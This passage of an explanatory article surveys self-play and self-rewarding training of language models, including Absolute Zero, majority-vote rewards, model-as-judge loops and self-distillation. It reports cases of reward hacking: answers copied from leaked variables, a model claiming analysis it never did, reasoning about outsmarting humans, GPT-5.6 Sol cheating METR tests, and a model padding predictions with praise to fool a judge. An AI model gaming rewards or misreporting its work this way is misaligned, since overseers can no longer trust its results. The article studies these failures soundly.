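The Coder version of Absolute Zero gained 10.2 points and beat Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best earlier model of this kind, by 1.8. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the plain base model, and Absolute Zero scored 1.8 points lower than it when trained from the same start. The Coder version's lead therefore partly reflects a better starting point. Several models trained on human maths problems also did better than Absolute Zero at maths. Still, coming this close to models trained on human-curated data without using any is impressive.

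Absolute Zero's training on code also improved maths scores far more than Zhao and colleagues expected from other work. Models trained on human coding problems gained only 0.65 points in maths on average, compared with 15.2 for Absolute Zero's Coder version. The comparison is a little unfair, because four of the six models trained on human problems started from the Instruct version, which already scored 37.0 in maths and had less room to improve. But the two that started from the Coder version gained only 3.6 and 4.6 points.

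Larger models gained more. The Coder versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from Meta, gained 3.2, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human maths problems.

The gains don't show whether the loop taught the models new skills or made existing ones easier to use. Alibaba's own instruction training had already brought the 7B base model to a score of 46.7, almost exactly the score it reached with Absolute Zero.

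To find out which parts of the method mattered, Zhao and colleagues removed them one at a time from the 7B base version.

| Version | Code | Maths | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full method | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Proposer prompted but not trained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| No earlier problems in the proposer's prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| No induction tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |

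Training the proposer added only 1.4 of the 7 points gained. Most of the proposer's contribution came from a fixed instruction to write problems unlike the earlier ones it was shown. Variety seems to have mattered more than the reward for difficulty.

### What the interpreter decides

The solver's reward is strictly independent of the model. Even if the model confidently predicts in every attempt that `f([1, 2, 3])` is 6, the interpreter still returns 4.

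The proposer's reward does depend on the model, because the same problem can earn 0.75 or nothing depending on the current solver. The reward is designed this way to keep the problems at the right difficulty for the solver.

The interpreter doesn't determine whether a problem is worth solving. In Go, the rules determine both the result and the goal. If the proposer wrote only string-reversal puzzles, the interpreter would still provide reliable answers, but the solver would be trained only on reversing strings.

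In one of the paper's examples, the proposer says its problem needs "deep algorithmic reasoning" and that the solver must recover a jumbled list from a reconstructed matrix. But the program it writes uses only the length of the list, not the numbers in it. The printed output implies that the list had 20 items, and any other list of that length would count as a correct answer. The solver still has to work out the length, so the exercise has some value, but it isn't the one the proposer described.

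The loop can also get stuck even if the interpreter never makes a mistake. If the solver answers every problem correctly on every attempt, all the proposer's rewards are 0 and all the solver's are 1. Training adjusts the model according to how far each reward differs from the average for its role and task type, so the model stops changing, however little it knows about problems it never poses. In practice, random variation in the proposals makes a complete standstill unlikely. But Zhao and colleagues saw signs of collapse when they chose the example problems by how recent they were, and went back to choosing them uniformly at random.

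### Problems with something left to teach

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that self-play loops keep improving only if each round gives the model more learnable information than the last. They divide the work among a proposer, a solver and a verifier that supplies the training signal. One model plays all three roles in the fully closed loops they consider, whereas Absolute Zero uses the interpreter as the verifier.

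They argue that computation can make information usable, which gives the model something to learn even if everything comes from its own parameters and further processing can't add information in the usual sense. Suppose the proposer writes a program that multiplies two numbers and picks 89 and 97 as the inputs. The interpreter returns 8,633. Finding the two numbers from 8,633 is much harder than multiplying them, so the proposer can set a problem that it couldn't solve itself.

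To measure what is learnable, they use a quantity called epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues introduced in 2026. Imagine compressing a body of data $X$ by first describing a model $P$ and then using it to encode the data. The best model minimizes the total length:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

The search covers only models within a given limit on size and computing time. The length $|P^*|$ is the epiplexity, the amount of structure worth learning. The other term measures what still looks random to a learner with those limits. A million zeros have almost no epiplexity because a tiny model describes them completely, and a million coin flips have almost none because no model helps predict them. Useful problems fall between these extremes, in a range that depends on the learner.

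The proposer's reward has a weakness, because a success rate in the middle range can mean either that a problem is at the right level for the solver or only that its answer is easy to guess. For example, a program might scramble a number thoroughly and return whether the result is odd or even. A solver that can't undo the scrambling guesses right about half the time, so the proposer earns about 0.5. Absolute Zero bans Python's standard hashing module, which does this kind of scrambling, but a proposer could write its own scrambling code.

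Liu and colleagues estimated the learnable structure (epiplexity) in Absolute Zero's three task types by training a model on the problems. For each token (a word or piece of a word), they measured how much the model's prediction error fell from its initial value by the end of training, then added up the differences. Induction problems contained much more learnable structure than the other two types. When they continued the self-play for several rounds, epiplexity fluctuated instead of rising, and they report that the solver got worse and the problems became more alike.

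These results support the diagnosis better than they support the word "only" in the title. The experiments were small, and Liu and colleagues call them diagnostic. They did not build a loop in which learnable information rises steadily and show that it keeps improving. Zhao and colleagues got large gains from the same basic method without a mechanism to ensure that rise. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that epiplexity is a new, little-tested measure and that some of the structure it counts may be useless for the task. They also cite trivial problems of the form $f(x)=x$ as a result from Absolute Zero. Zhao and colleagues describe something close to this in a variant they dropped, where the proposer had to build new programs out of old ones and often wrote programs that just returned the old program's result.

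They propose improving the proposer and verifier along with the solver, increasing the model's size or thinking time as problems get richer, and letting the proposer look for outside material such as documents. The last remedy adds facts the model didn't have, whereas the first two help it make more of what it already has.

Some evidence suggests that outside material widens the range of problems models write. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), Yu, Mou and colleagues had several models write 1,000 tasks each and estimated how many distinct kinds of task each produced. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 produced the equivalent of 12 kinds and GPT-5.5 about 11. Prompting with a full set of 175 existing tasks raised the figure to 29, more than the 20 in the set itself. But they didn't train a solver on these tasks, and variety alone may not help. When Zhao and colleagues started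 their pool with human problems from the coding site LeetCode, the model improved faster at coding early on but levelled off at about the same score as without them, and its maths scores were lower.

Yu and colleagues also report that three rounds of self-training raised the score of a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters from 37.1 to 40.3 and that of one with 7 billion from 45.3 to 50.6, but further rounds added little or made the models worse. The training used pseudo-labels, which are answers produced by a model and treated as correct, so errors could build up. The result is therefore weak evidence about Absolute Zero, where an interpreter prevents this by running each program to get the correct output in every round.

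### Games and software bugs

Another way to get new problems is to have language models play games. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains them by self-play on zero-sum games to improve their general reasoning. As in Go, the rules determine the winner, and the opponent gets stronger as the learner does, so nobody has to design a reward for difficulty.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) say in *Position*, the slides for their paper, that a loop of proposer and solver is not real self-play, because it is not a zero-sum game and has no equilibrium. They think it is closer to a self-generated curriculum. Absolute Zero is closer to a zero-sum game than this suggests. If we ignore the penalties for wrong answers and bad formatting, the proposer's reward and the solver's average reward add up to 1 for every problem that the solver solves at least once. When the solver never solves a problem, both get nothing, which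 discourages the proposer from setting impossible problems.

Zero-sum games have a clearer standard of good play, but that standard only measures skill at the game. A model could become excellent at a card game without getting any better at algebra, so checking whether the skill transfers takes a separate benchmark, as it does for Absolute Zero.

Fixing software bugs is closer to work that people want done. In self-play, the model puts a bug into a working program, writes tests that expose it, and then tries to fix it. The original program provides information from outside the model, since somebody wrote it to do a job. Running the code can confirm that the tests pass on the original program and fail on the broken one, but the model decides what the tests cover.

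For example, a program might find the largest number in a list by keeping track of the largest so far. The model breaks it by starting that value at 0, so the program wrongly returns 0 for a list of negative numbers. The model then writes one test, which checks that [−5, −2] gives −2. A repair that starts at −1,000 passes this test but fails on [−5,000]. Running the code fully checks the answer to a deduction problem, which has only one correct output, but tests check a repair only on the cases they include. When the same model writes the tests and the repairs, both are likely to miss cases that it tends to overlook.

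### Passing the check without doing the task

People can write bad tests too. Suppose a task asks for the median of a list, and its author thinks the median of [1, 2, 3, 4] is 2 instead of 2.5. A correct program will fail, and a program with the author's mistake will pass. As with the wolves labelled as dogs, every model trained on this test learns the mistake. Tests can also be too narrow. If every test list is already in order, a program that returns the middle item without sorting will pass.

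In deduction tasks, Absolute Zero avoids mistakes like the median one because the program itself defines the right answer. Abduction leaves more room for shortcuts. In the multiplication example, the solver was supposed to find 89 and 97, but 1 and 8,633 have the same product. Unless the program rules out 1, the interpreter would accept that pair, and the solver would be rewarded without having factored the number.

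Some of the programs in Zhao and colleagues' experiments also gave away the answer in variables defined outside the function. When the researchers removed these variables, performance on the self-play tasks fell. Removing comments, which sometimes contained hints for the solver, hurt performance significantly as well. The researchers left the leaked answers in, arguing that the solver may still learn from reasoning its way to an answer it can see. That may be right, but the solver gets the same reward whether it works out the answer or copies it.

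The same is true of any check of the final answer alone. In a demonstration after training, Zhao and colleagues gave their 14-billion-parameter model a function that returns true only for the solution to a well-known number puzzle. The model listed the conditions, wrote that it had found the solution "after detailed analysis or by running the code", and gave 4 and 13. This is correct, but the printed response contains no such analysis, and the model may have remembered the answer. During training with Llama, they also saw reasoning that included the aim "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A reward based on the answer doesn't discourage such reasoning if the answer is right.

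When no program can check the answer, a separate language model can act as a fixed judge, but it makes systematic mistakes. Yu and colleagues tested judges on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. GPT-5.1 chose correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance. With a written list of criteria it reached 75%, and the best judge reached 84%. Even the best judge still made many mistakes that a model trained against it could exploit.

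A June 2026 evaluation gives an idea of how much this can matter with a capable model. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In some attempts the model cheated, getting a passing score without doing the task as intended. The time horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those attempts, and METR did not consider the figures robust. The scores did not change the model, because this was an evaluation. If a training program had used the same checks as rewards and counted the cheating as success, its updates would have made the cheating more common.

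## Majority votes and self-grading: rewards taken from the model's own answers

For many questions, no program can check the answer. One substitute is to ask a language model the same question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model this way in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* and compared it with the same model trained on the correct answers.

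They call the method Self-Rewarded Training. In each round, the current model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. A program reads the final answer from each solution and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label. Every solution $y$ then earns

$$r(y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if its final answer is the most common one}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and one reinforcement-learning update makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose 20 of the 32 solutions end in 12, and the other 12 end in something else. The average reward is 0.625, so each solution ending in 12 is 0.375 above average and each of the others is 0.625 below. If all 32 agree, every reward equals the average and the problem no longer changes the model, whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

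Only the problems come from outside the model. The reward isn't strictly independent of the model, because the same solution can get a reward of 1 at one point in training and 0 later if the model's most common answer has changed.

### What a vote does to the leading answer

Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose the model is right 60% of the time. The majority of five independent answers is right if at least three of them are:

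$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.68$$

If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation shows that the majority vote is right 32% of the time. Now suppose each round of training made the model exactly as accurate as its last majority vote.

| Chance of being right | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Right answer leads | 60% | 68% | 81% | 95% |
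| Wrong answer leads | 40% | 32% | 19% | 5% |

This map has fixed points at 0%, 50% and 100%, and any lead for either answer moves the model away from 50%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states a similar result for reinforcement learning with a majority reward, where the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1 even if that answer is wrong.

More votes don't help when the model's most common answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate errors caused by sampling too few answers from errors that occur because the model's most common answer is wrong. The first kind shrinks exponentially as the number of votes grows. By their bound, if the model is right 40% of the time, a vote of 201 answers is right less than 2% of the time. They propose smaller updates on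 questions where the vote is close, which limits the damage from sampling errors. But they note that a wrong answer with a large majority looks as reliable as a right one, and distinguishing them generally requires outside information.

When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win the vote even if the model gives it less than half the time. If the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time, a vote over many samples will almost certainly pick the correct one.

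Training on majority votes can also raise a model's average accuracy while leaving it unable to answer some questions correctly. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of seven questions correctly and a 40% chance on each of three others, for an average of 54%, and its most common answer to each of those three is wrong. If training runs until the model always gives its initially most common answer to each question, accuracy rises to 70%. The model has learned no new facts about any question, and it now never gets the other three right.

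### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the same family as most of the Absolute Zero models. They trained it separately on three collections of problems and tested it on competition problems that were in none of them. With each collection, the model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training. When trained on MATH or on a set of past problems from the American AIME competition, it did about as well as a model trained on the real answers.

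The third collection, DAPO, has 17,398 problems and is harder. Accuracy on the test problems rose for about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply. With training on real answers, accuracy kept improving, and its final level was the higher of the two: the self-rewarded model's peak was about 75% of it. As the self-rewarded model's accuracy fell, its reward for agreeing with itself jumped. Its solutions had become almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. The same happened on MATH when the researchers trained for more than two passes through the data.

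Giving the same answer to every question is the best possible policy under the reward, because the model then always agrees with itself. The arithmetic for a single question shows how a wrong majority answer can take over, but this collapse is worse because the model stops answering the question at all. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller model trained by majority vote on science questions. Asked to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out in its reasoning that it needed 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same with a problem about a wheel. Both solutions earned the full reward.

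The simplest of the three remedies Shafayat and colleagues tried was to hold back 1% of DAPO with its real answers and stop training when accuracy on those problems peaked. They also trained on only the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse and brought accuracy close to that of training on all of DAPO with real answers. They could select these problems without labels by choosing the ones on which the model's answers agreed with each other most often.

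The third remedy was to take all the votes from the starting model and keep them fixed. Training became much more stable and reached a similar accuracy. The pseudo-labels still contain the starting model's mistakes, but the model being trained can no longer raise its reward by changing which answers count as correct.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) uses several views of each problem, including a rephrased version. In its experiments with three Qwen models on MATH, performance under plain majority voting eventually fell sharply, while the new method's vote accuracy stayed stable on both the original and rephrased problems. In principle, a model could still take the shortcut of answering 0 to every problem, because its answers to the original and rephrased versions would match.

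### How a model can outdo its own votes

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) uses the majority reward to train a model on the same questions it will be tested on, without revealing the correct answers. Zuo and colleagues introduced it in *TTRL* (2025) and reported that a model could become more accurate than the votes it had learned from. On MATH-500, training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 64-answer majority vote from 66.4% to 85.2%. Even the trained model's single answers were more accurate on average than the original vote.

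Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the effect of training on a question depends more on the batch than on the question itself. Each training step adds up the corrections from many questions and applies them to one set of parameters, so training can overturn a question's original majority answer. If the questions did not affect one another, the original majority would win every time. In their measurements, a question's own correction accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, and they estimate that the whole update made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

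Random mistakes can cancel in such a sum. Suppose each correct reward $r$, which is 0 or 1, has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped. Its expected value is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)r + \varepsilon(1-r) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)r$$

Only differences from the average reward affect training, so the constant $\varepsilon$ drops out. With 30% of rewards flipped, the expected update is 40% of its proper size but points in the right direction. Mistakes that push the model the same way on every question add up instead of cancelling.

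Wilson and colleagues tested this on one set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They estimated the cosine between the expected update under each reward and the update under the real answers. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means they partly oppose each other. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

| Reward | Rewards that are wrong | Cosine with the correct update |
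|---|---:|---:|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Correct rewards flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Correct rewards flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Correct rewards flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

The length rule flipped the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest wrong ones, so it trained the model to give shorter responses to every question. It did far more harm than flipping the same number of rewards at random.

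This account explains the early gains well. It also fits the later collapse, because answering 0 to everything is a mistake shared by every question. But Wilson and colleagues trained for only about 20 steps, whereas the decline on DAPO began after hundreds. Even in their short runs, errors built up slightly faster than independent errors would. Training on the real answers did better on problems outside the training set. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-answer vote rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with real answers and to 77.2% with majority votes. Single-answer accuracy rose by similar amounts, 26 and 24 points respectively. So training on majority votes mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would already have reached by voting.

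Wilson and colleagues caution that Qwen models, the only ones they trained, also improve with some rewards that have nothing to do with correctness. Gains on these models are therefore weaker evidence that the votes were informative. Wilson and colleagues also partly disagree with Shafayat and colleagues about fixed labels, having found that votes from the starting model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but delivered much less of the correct update. Fixed labels may slow early learning but make training more stable, though the two teams used different models and lengths of training.

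R-Zero, a system by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, has the model write the questions, as Absolute Zero does, but takes the answers from majority votes. No interpreter corrects these answers, so the labels get worse as the questions get harder. If the proposer selects questions with two possible answers on which the solver is evenly split, the vote is no more reliable than chance. The proposer may also repeat the same kind of question, which makes the solver's mistakes less likely to cancel out.

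### Rewards for confidence

A model can also earn a reward for being confident, without any vote. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. INTUITOR, a method of this kind, uses a measure called self-certainty, which averages over the $T$ tokens of a response how far these probabilities are from uniform:

$$R_{\text{cert}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(U \,\|\, \pi_t\bigr)$$

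Here $U$ gives every token the same probability, $\pi_t$ is the model's distribution for token $t$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between them. With a vocabulary of two tokens, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is 0 if their probabilities are 50% and 50%, 0.51 if they are 90% and 10%, and 1.61 if they are 99% and 1%. It doesn't depend on which token is more likely, so a wrong answer gets the same reward as an equally confident correct one.

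In Wilson and colleagues' comparison, the update from the INTUITOR reward had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the correct update, lower than that of majority voting. INTUITOR gives higher scores to confident responses on every question, so its errors point partly in the same direction.

In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) found that training only on votes made responses longer and more random, while training only on self-certainty, a confidence reward, reduced them to templates of about 100 tokens. With either reward alone, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, eventually fell to 0%.

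They therefore combined the two rewards. The model wrote seven solutions to each problem, and each solution earned a voting reward equal to the share of solutions with the same answer. They rescaled this reward and the self-certainty reward separately so that neither dominated, then weighted them equally. They also penalized large changes to the 2% of tokens that contributed most to the loss of variety. At the end of training, the model's accuracy was about 89% of its peak.

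Much of this stability came from the penalty. Without it, the model still broke down at around step 240 of 340, even with both rewards. Both rewards come from the same model, so a wrong answer that it gives often and confidently scores well on both. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes adding a check with an outside tool, which can correct a common wrong answer before training reinforces it.

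### When exploration prevents collapse

Another remedy is to reward variety. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong such a reward must be. They study a single problem with $n$ possible answers and give each answer $i$ a score $z_i$, which determines its probability $p_i$. In the simplest case, training changes the scores at the rate

$$\dot z_i = p_i\Bigl(p_i - \sum_j p_j^2\Bigr) + c\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}-p_i\Bigr)$$

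The first term raises the probability of answers that agree with many others. The second pulls all the probabilities toward $1/n$, with a strength set by the exploration coefficient $c$.

With ten possible answers, the outcome depends on whether $c$ is below 0.1, above about 0.28, or in between. Below 0.1, the answer that led at the start almost always takes over. Above 0.28, the model always ends up giving each answer a 10% chance, which prevents collapse but also erases everything it had learned about the problem. In between, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities. For example, suppose $c$ is 0.2, one answer leads, and the other nine are equally likely. If the leader starts above about 24%, it settles at about 76%. If it starts lower, the model moves toward equal chances.

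Exploration can't turn a wrong majority into a right one, because it treats all answers alike and so never changes which are more likely. It can keep the right answer among the model's samples, where a later check might find it. It needs a smaller coefficient if applied early, before the most common answer becomes more dominant. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's outputs more random, changes how fast the model collapses onto one answer but not whether it does.

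The required strength of the reward for variety also depends on where it enters the calculation. GRPO, a common training method, takes the difference between each solution's reward and the group average, then divides it by the spread of rewards in the group. If a bonus for rare answers is added before this division, Hwang and Hwang calculate that its coefficient must exceed $1/\log(G-1)$ for groups of $G$ solutions, or about 0.37 for groups of 16. If it is added afterwards, the coefficient must be about two to three times larger.

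They tested the bonus in TTRL with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500. Adding it before the division prevented collapse and raised the chance that at least one of 32 solutions was right, but made single answers less accurate. The mathematical model also treats each problem separately, so it leaves out the help from other problems that Wilson and colleagues measured.

### The model as its own judge

Voting requires short answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for essays or advice. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had a model write several responses to a request and then score them itself. Training made the higher-scoring responses more likely, and the updated model wrote and judged the next set.

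Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer mathematical guarantees for such loops, with a simplified reward. Instead of judging a response, their model scores it by the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that response. Each round maximizes this score, with a penalty for moving far from the previous model. If $\beta$ sets how weak the penalty is, the exact solution for a prompt $x$ is

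$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. Two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% move to 69% and 31%, then to 84% and 16%. The effect is very close to that of the five-answer vote, and it strengthens a wrong leading answer as much as a correct one.

Fu and colleagues prove that the influence of the starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds, and that the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of samples. They assume that the model can represent the exact solution of each round and that, for every prompt in every round, the most likely response has at least some minimum probability and leads the second most likely by at least some minimum margin.

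The guarantee is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Fu and colleagues count a round as a failure when the model assigns its most likely response a probability of 50% or less. A starting model is "poor" in this sense if it spreads its probability over many responses, even if the most likely ones are excellent. The result explains how the model comes to concentrate its probability on one response, but it gives no reason to expect that response to be good unless the most likely response was good to begin with.

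*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses self-scoring as one part of a larger system. One model both writes requests and answers them. A separately trained reward model scores the answers, and the request writer earns more when the answers score badly. With one reward model, the answerer learned to respond to most requests with Python code, even when this was plainly unhelpful. Kuba and colleagues then added a second score, in which a frozen copy of the starting model gave up to seven points for qualities such as a clear request and a useful answer. They found that, with this addition, training could continue more or less indefinitely.

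The starting model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the version trained by self-play beat it 40.6% of the time, and a version trained on an existing set of requests beat it 40.9% of the time. Both gains are modest, since an identical copy would win a third of the time, with wins, ties and losses equally common. "Data-free" in the title refers only to the requests. The main reward came from a model that had already learned from other data, so these results are little evidence of what a model could achieve with only its own judgement.

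A separate judge doesn't prevent this kind of exploitation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes training a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to a command, with a language-model judge scoring each prediction. The trained model learned to add praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate.

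The team made three changes. On some examples, a program checked the prediction, and the judge's score counted nine times as much as the program's result. The judge had to require an exact match wherever the environment's response was predictable, so praise there earned no reward. A stricter procedure separated the prediction from the model's reasoning before the judge saw it. The judge was still useful for responses that no simple rule could score.

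### Whether checking is easier than answering

Defenders of self-training reply that a model can often recognize a good answer that it can't reliably produce. For example, an equation that may take many steps to solve can be checked by substituting the proposed solution. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. If it is large enough, a model's judgement can improve its answers even though both come from the same parameters.

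The evidence for this is good where a check involves a different and easier calculation, as in Absolute Zero's factoring example. The evidence from voting is less direct, because a vote doesn't check anything. If the model makes the same algebraic slip in 20 of 32 solutions, the wrong answer wins the vote and is rewarded. Shafayat and colleagues treat voting as having a positive gap when the majority answer is more accurate than a single one. Their early gains show that this was often true at the start of training. But the gap disappears as training succeeds, because voting can't improve the accuracy of a model that always gives the same answer.

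A model's judgement is less dependable for open-ended work. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the judge did little better than chance until it was given written criteria, which improved it considerably. But such criteria add outside information about what makes an answer good.

### Peer prediction and shared mistakes

Drawing the signal from several models avoids relying on one model's opinion of itself. Qiu, Carroll and Allen, in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, use peer prediction. This method rewards an answer for helping to predict what other models will answer, without using the correct answer. A simple version of such a score, for model A's answer $a$ and model B's answer $b$, is

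$$\log\frac{P(b\mid a)}{P(b)}$$

Suppose A and B answer yes-or-no questions for which each answer is correct half the time. Each model is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of questions, so the average score is

$$0.68\ln\frac{0.68}{0.5}+0.32\ln\frac{0.32}{0.5}\approx 0.07$$

If A says "yes" to everything, its answers don't help predict B's, so its score is 0. This removes the reward for the shortcut that ruined Self-Rewarded Training, where a constant answer earned the maximum score.

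Qiu and colleagues tested their peer prediction method on a model with eight billion parameters that had been deliberately trained to be less truthful. The method restored most of the lost truthfulness, although the model that calculated the reward had only 0.135 billion parameters. They also found that ordinary language-model judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger. These results are encouraging for supervising strong models with weak ones, but the first experiment shows that peer prediction can recover truthful behaviour a model used to have, which is easier than teaching it facts it never knew.

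Correlated mistakes are a serious problem for this approach. Suppose A and B are still right 80% of the time but make the same mistakes. They then always agree, so the average score in the simple version above rises about tenfold, from 0.07 to $\ln 2\approx0.69$, although neither model has become more accurate. Training on this score could favour a popular misconception over a correct answer that only one model gives.

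Using models from different developers helps if their mistakes differ, but models trained on much of the same web text may share many misconceptions. Researchers can measure this overlap on questions with known answers, but they would have to assume it is similar on questions nobody can answer yet.

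## Self-distillation: a model trained on its own predictions

Distillation is training one model to reproduce the outputs of another model or of a slower procedure, as when AlphaGo Zero's network learns to match the results of its search. In self-distillation, the student has the same architecture as its teacher. The basic procedure is to train a model on real labels, then train a fresh copy on the first model's predictions for the same inputs. That copy can serve as the teacher for another.

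The students often do better than their teachers on new data. This is surprising because a single set of predictions replaces the real labels and adds no information about the task, whereas a majority vote combines many answers. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, traced the improvement to regularization, which pushes a model toward simple solutions.

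### Every round shrinks weak patterns the most

Ridge regression, which penalizes large or complicated fits, shows the effect in a simplified form. Think of the labels as a sum of separate patterns, such as a slow trend and a rapid wiggle. If a pattern has size $z$ in the labels, the model fits it with the size $a$ that minimizes

$$(z-a)^2 + \frac{c}{d}\,a^2$$

Here $c$ is the strength of the penalty, and $d$ is larger for patterns the model can represent easily. Setting the derivative to zero gives $a = \frac{d}{d+c}\,z$. A copy that learns from these predictions shrinks the pattern by the same factor again, so after $t$ fits

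$$a_t = \left(\frac{d}{d+c}\right)^{t} z$$

With $c = 1$, each fit keeps 90% of a strong pattern with $d = 9$ and 50% of a weak one with $d = 1$. After ten fits, including the one on real labels, 35% of the strong pattern and 0.1% of the weak one remain.

Suppose the truth is a strong pattern of size 10, and measurement noise has added a weak pattern of size 6 to the labels. The error in the last column is the squared distance from the truth.

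| Fits | Strong pattern | Weak pattern | Error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (the labels) | 10.00 | 6.00 | 36.0 |
| 1 | 9.00 | 3.00 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 8.10 | 1.50 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 7.29 | 0.75 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 5.90 | 0.19 | 16.8 |
| 10 | 3.49 | 0.01 | 42.4 |

The second fit removes more noise than signal. After that, little noise is left, and further fits mostly remove signal. A single fit can't do as well here, since its error is at least 7.3 whatever the penalty. Repeating the fit widens the gap between strong and weak patterns in a way that adjusting the penalty of a single fit can't.

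If the weak pattern had been real and the strong one noise, the same procedure would have removed the real pattern first. The improvement therefore depends on the assumption, built into the penalty, that patterns the model represents easily are more likely to be real. Each round of self-distillation applies this assumption again without checking it.

The estimate for the looping state in the first section settled at the correct value because every round used the reward. In this procedure, the labels are used only in the first fit. The map from one model to the next is still a contraction, but its only fixed point is zero, whatever the labels were.

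Mobahi and colleagues don't fix the penalty. They fix a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and each round looks for the smoothest function whose mean squared error against the current targets is at most $\varepsilon$. The value of $c$ that achieves this changes from round to round. Once the targets are small enough, the zero function is within the tolerance, so the model collapses to exactly zero after a finite number of rounds. With a fixed penalty it would only approach zero. For $K$ training examples with labels $y$, the paper guarantees at least

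$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{\lVert y\rVert}{\sqrt{K\varepsilon}}-1\right)$$

rounds before the collapse, where $\kappa$ is the largest $d$ divided by the smallest. If $\lVert y\rVert$ is 19 times $\sqrt{K\varepsilon}$ and $\kappa$ is 9, that is two rounds. A tolerance of exactly zero would make every model reproduce its targets perfectly, and self-distillation would change nothing.

In the paper's small example, the model fits 11 noisy points from a sine wave. Self-distillation first improves the curve and then flattens it too much, and the solution collapses after the third round. Mobahi and colleagues also self-distilled neural networks over many rounds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small labelled pictures. Accuracy on new pictures rose at first and then fell, while accuracy on the original training labels dropped. The theory covers neural networks only when they are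 extremely wide, so these results support the explanation but don't prove it for ordinary networks.

### Keeping the real labels

The decline is not inevitable if the real labels stay in every round. Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, studied linear regression with the target

$$\xi\,\hat y + (1-\xi)\,y$$

where $\hat y$ is the teacher's prediction and $y$ is the real label. The weight $\xi$ can differ between rounds and can lie outside the range from 0 to 1.

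Such weights can remove noise very effectively. In the example above, with a penalty of 0.1 and a weight of 11, the first model fits the strong pattern at 9.89 and the weak one at 60/11. The new targets are 11 × 9.89 − 10 × 10 = 8.79 for the strong pattern and 11 × 60/11 − 10 × 6 = 0 for the weak one. The second model fits them at 8.69 and 0, for an error of 1.7.

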